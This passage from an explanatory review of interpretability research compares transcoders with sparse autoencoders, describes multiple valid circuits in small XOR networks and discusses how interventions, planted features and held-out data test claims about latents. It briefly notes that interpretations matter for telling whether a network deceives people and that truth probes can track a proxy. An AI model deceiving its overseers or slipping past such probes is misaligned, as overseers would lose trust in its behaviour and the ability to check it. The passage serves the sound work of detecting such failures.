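The output y is thus a sum of at most 8 columns of V_out, weighted by the neurons' activity. These columns form the kind of dictionary that a sparse autoencoder is trained to learn. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. They scored 0.866 on automated descriptions, compared with 0.605 for the neurons of an ordinary transformer that predicts text equally well.

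The study compared autoencoders, which reconstruct y from y, with transcoders, which predict y from the layer's input x. Both had 8,192 latents, which matches the true number. The table shows the average cosine similarity between each true column and the closest learned atom.

| Rule for choosing active latents | Transcoder | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 8 active (the true number) | 0.709 | 0.464 |
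| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 | 0.365 |

Random atoms in 256 dimensions would score about 0.25. The transcoders came closer to the true atoms in every setting and predicted y more accurately. The results hardly varied across three seeds. So a typical autoencoder atom was far from any true one, even though the data fit the autoencoder's assumptions exactly and the designers knew the right size and sparsity.

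The paper argues that an autoencoder can rebuild y from convenient directions that the network doesn't use, whereas a transcoder has to reproduce the layer's computation. But the transcoder can also find the code more easily. One matrix multiplication is enough to tell from x which neurons are active, and this is what the transcoder's encoder does. A one-step encoder working from y may get the code wrong even with the true dictionary, as in Cui and colleagues' examples. The paper responds that transcoders still do better when their selection rule differs from the network's, but in those settings they still receive x as input. Giving the autoencoder a proper search for the code would separate the two explanations.

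### Several circuits for one behavior

The sparse transformer also lets researchers look for circuits, small sets of neurons that produce a particular behavior. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its usual probability, and removing them cut that probability to a fifth. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", 3 neurons gave "mirror" 96% of its usual probability. But removing them left "mirror" with 90%, so other neurons must be able to produce the same prediction.

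In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this ambiguity in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different parts of this network compute XOR perfectly on their own.

Even a single circuit had several valid interpretations of its neurons. Suppose a neuron has activity 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when only one is true and 1.2 when both are. It computes "at least one is true" with a threshold of 0.3 and "both are true" with a threshold of 0.8. Méloux and colleagues accepted an interpretation only if it fit the computation from each neuron to the next. This excluded some interpretations, but several remained.

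The researchers also started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first and not the second, or the second and not the first". To test a candidate, they ran the network on one input, replaced part of its internal state with the state from another input, and checked that the output changed as it would if the network used that algorithm. Two different algorithms passed every test, each in more than one place in the network.

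XOR has only four possible inputs, so few tests can rule out a wrong explanation. A larger task would exclude more explanations, but a larger network also contains many more candidate circuits. Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network may be content with any explanation that works. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to know whether the network is deceiving people, since two circuits can match on every input tested so far and differ on the next.

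### What interventions, planted features and held-out predictions add

Barez and colleagues report recent calls for interpretability claims to be both falsifiable and reproducible. Agreement between runs is evidence only of reproducibility. Researchers have three main ways to try to falsify a claim about a latent.

Interventions test whether the network uses the latent. In the sparse transformer, setting a hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" and "ate" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. But the XOR network passed every intervention test for two different algorithms, and atoms held near random directions passed the editing test as well as trained ones. A successful intervention shows that a direction has the expected effect, but does not establish whether that direction is a unit of the network's computation.

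Researchers can count a method's errors when they plant the features it should find. Failure on planted features is stronger evidence than success. The sparse transformer has the structure that autoencoders assume, so if an autoencoder misses the transformer's atoms, the data can't be the cause. A method that finds planted atoms might still fail on an ordinary network, whose activations may not be sparse sums. Similarly, the planted distractors "Banana" and "Shed" show that CCS can find another feature instead of truth, but not how often it does so on ordinary prompts.

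Testing predictions on held-out data guards against coincidence. With 73,728 latents, some will match almost any concept on a small sample, but most of these matches disappear on new data. The automated descriptions are tested in this way against the latent's activity on new text. However, descriptions of single-word latents in random networks pass easily, because they are accurate even though the network has learned nothing.

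New data also can't distinguish between two explanations that make the same predictions. Suppose Alice is right about 95% of film reviews. A probe that detects Alice's opinion would then score 95% on new reviews, which most people would take as good evidence that it detects the truth. Of 1,000 reviews, researchers can use only the 50 that Alice gets wrong to distinguish between these explanations. To use such cases, they have to find them and know the right answers, which is hardest for the questions where they would most like to rely on the probe.
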